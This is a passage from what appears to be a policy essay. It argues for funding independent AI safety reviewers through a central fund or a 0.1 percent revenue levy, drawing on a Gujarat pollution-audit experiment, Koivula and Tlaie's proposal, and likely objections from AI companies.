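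The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so we can't tell from it how much central payment would achieve by itself. A fund that paid reviewers centrally but let developers choose them would copy only part of the system that worked.

### What carries over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, because it requires only a fund and a standard fee. Repeat checks would be harder but seem feasible. A second team could rerun some of a reviewer's tests or read a sample of the same logs.

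Even occasional checks can discourage dishonesty. Suppose a reviewer softens five findings in a report, and a second team checks each finding with a probability of 20 percent:

*chance of checking at least one softened finding = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent*

The second team might not notice that a reviewer has softened a finding, because AI reviews involve more judgment than pollution readings do. A pollution auditor who records a false number has clearly done something wrong, but an AI reviewer can be lenient by choosing an easy question or describing a worrying result mildly, and another expert might agree with either choice in good faith. The checks should therefore cover which questions the reviewer left out as well as whether the answers were right.

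Random assignment would be the hardest part to copy. Gujarat had many auditors who could do the same job, while only a few organizations can examine a frontier developer, and they have different specialties. A draw among all of them could assign SecureBio, a biosecurity group, to study misalignment. A fund could draw names within each specialty, but if only three groups were qualified, each developer would get the same group about a third of the time, and developers and reviewers would soon know one another well.

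A regulator could also punish the factories for breaking pollution limits, so an honest report could have consequences. AI developers mostly face no comparable limits on dangerous behavior in their models. Making reviews more truthful could still influence customers, investors and legislators, but it may not reduce risks as it reduced pollution in Gujarat.

Eight developers are also far too few for a similar experiment on whole companies. A fund could instead choose at random which sections of their risk reports get a second review. After a few years, the fund could see whether reviewers wrote differently when they knew a second team might check their work.

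### Koivula and Tlaie's plan

In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie published the most detailed plan for pooled funding discussed here. They want frontier developers to pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare this to what large American companies pay for financial audits.

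An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum requirements for assessors, such as experience in red teaming and good internal security, and approve a list of methods, which it could update as the technology changes. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. After a set period, an assessor would have to hand a company over to another assessor.

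The plan stops companies from choosing their own reviewers, which experts worry about in the current arrangements, according to Reuters. It also resembles how industrial inspection developed in Germany. After a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers, which grew into the inspection organizations now known as TÜV. Companies can therefore pay collectively for credible inspections. But those entrepreneurs had an interest in keeping their own boilers from exploding, while the public would bear much of the harm from a dangerous AI model.

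Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, could convene the founding members and provide the first money. This would save time because the forum could expand its existing AI Safety Fund. But the forum's member companies would then have a lot of influence over how the new fund started. If contributions remained voluntary, a company could also refuse to join, or could leave after an unfavorable report.

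Rotation has a drawback in a field this small. Developers spend months setting up secure access for an evaluator, and the evaluator needs time to learn how the company works. If METR had to leave Anthropic after three years, its replacement might know much less. Changing the lead reviewers but keeping the same organization would preserve more knowledge, though it would do less to keep the organization from getting too close to the developer.

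Capital spending is also an awkward basis for contributions. A company that rents its computing power may record little capital spending even if it trains very powerful models. One that builds data centers for many purposes would have to estimate what share of that spending to count. The fund would need to include rented compute to treat both companies fairly.

### What a revenue levy would raise

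A levy on revenue avoids some of these accounting problems. In August 2026, press reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at more than $40 billion and Anthropic's at more than $65 billion, or about $105 billion combined. A levy of 0.1 percent would raise:

*0.001 × $105 billion = $105 million a year*

Anthropic would pay $65 million and OpenAI $40 million. Each company takes in its share in less than nine hours. The $105 million would cover the 40 embedded reviewers and leave $65 million for repeat checks, human baselines and training. A fifth of the total would provide $21 million for repeat checks.

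Annualized revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, so for fast-growing companies it exceeds what they earned in the past 12 months. A levy on last year's revenue would have raised considerably less. However, Axios reported in late September that OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, and with that figure the levy would raise about $135 million.

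Basing payments on revenue has its own weaknesses. A company could train a dangerous model before it sold anything, and it would then owe nothing. A minimum payment for anyone who uses more than a set number of FLOP to train a model would cover this case. Google and Meta would also have to work out how much of their advertising revenue depends on AI. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by basing a diversified company's payment on its AI spending.

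### Who would run it

A legislature should fix the rate in law for several years. If companies could renegotiate it each year, they could threaten to cut the budget after a critical report. If ministers controlled the rate, a government that wanted to protect its leading AI company could do the same. Sarbanes-Oxley set a precedent when it created a board to oversee auditors and funded it through fees on listed companies instead of an annual appropriation.

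The people who distribute the money need protection too. An independent non-profit could distribute it, as Koivula and Tlaie propose, with a board whose members mostly have no financial interest in AI companies. Developers could object to a reviewer over a conflict of interest or poor security, but they would have to give their reasons in writing. Where a state licenses IVOs, the fund could choose reviewers from among them. The fund should also give groups enough money to keep their teams together between reviews.

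A government could pay reviewers from general taxation instead of a levy. Public agencies don't need the companies' business, and a law can give them access that no private fund could demand. But their budgets depend on politics, as the uncertainty over the American institute shows, and they can rarely match METR's salaries. Some governments also invest in AI companies or rely on their models for defense, which gives them reasons to prefer favorable reviews. A levy collected by the state but spent by an independent body would avoid some of these problems.

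### Objections from companies

The companies would probably worry most about leaks of trade secrets. Reuters reported in October that this fear had led Anthropic and OpenAI to seek significant control over what reviewers could publish. With a central fund, they would also lose the power to choose who sees those secrets. Their concern is legitimate, particularly if the fund sent the same reviewer to several competitors. Security requirements and separate teams for each developer would reduce the risk, as METR's arrangement at Anthropic already does, but would make each review more expensive.

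Anthropic could argue that it already expects to spend $200 million a year, about three times its $65 million share of the levy. But if the law let companies deduct what they spend on evaluators they choose, Anthropic might owe nothing, and the fund would have little money. A partial deduction would be a reasonable compromise if every company still paid enough to fund at least one reviewer it hadn't chosen.

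Companies might also complain that foreign competitors would not have to pay. At 0.1 percent, the levy is too small to affect prices much, though the time staff spend on reviews could cost more than the levy. Legislators could require anyone selling a frontier model in their country to contribute, which would exempt only developers who don't do business there.

Antitrust law could be a problem for a voluntary fund, because competitors would be coordinating on something they all buy. Koivula and Tlaie think an independent administrator would help. A levy set by law would largely avoid the problem, since companies would be obeying a statute instead of agreeing among themselves.

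Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned that a handful of entities should not control oversight. A single fund, like a dominant donor, could end up deciding which evaluators survive. If the money were split between two funds, a group rejected by one could apply to the other. Each fund would need its own staff, but if each spent $3 million a year on administration, the total would be less than 6 percent of the $105 million.
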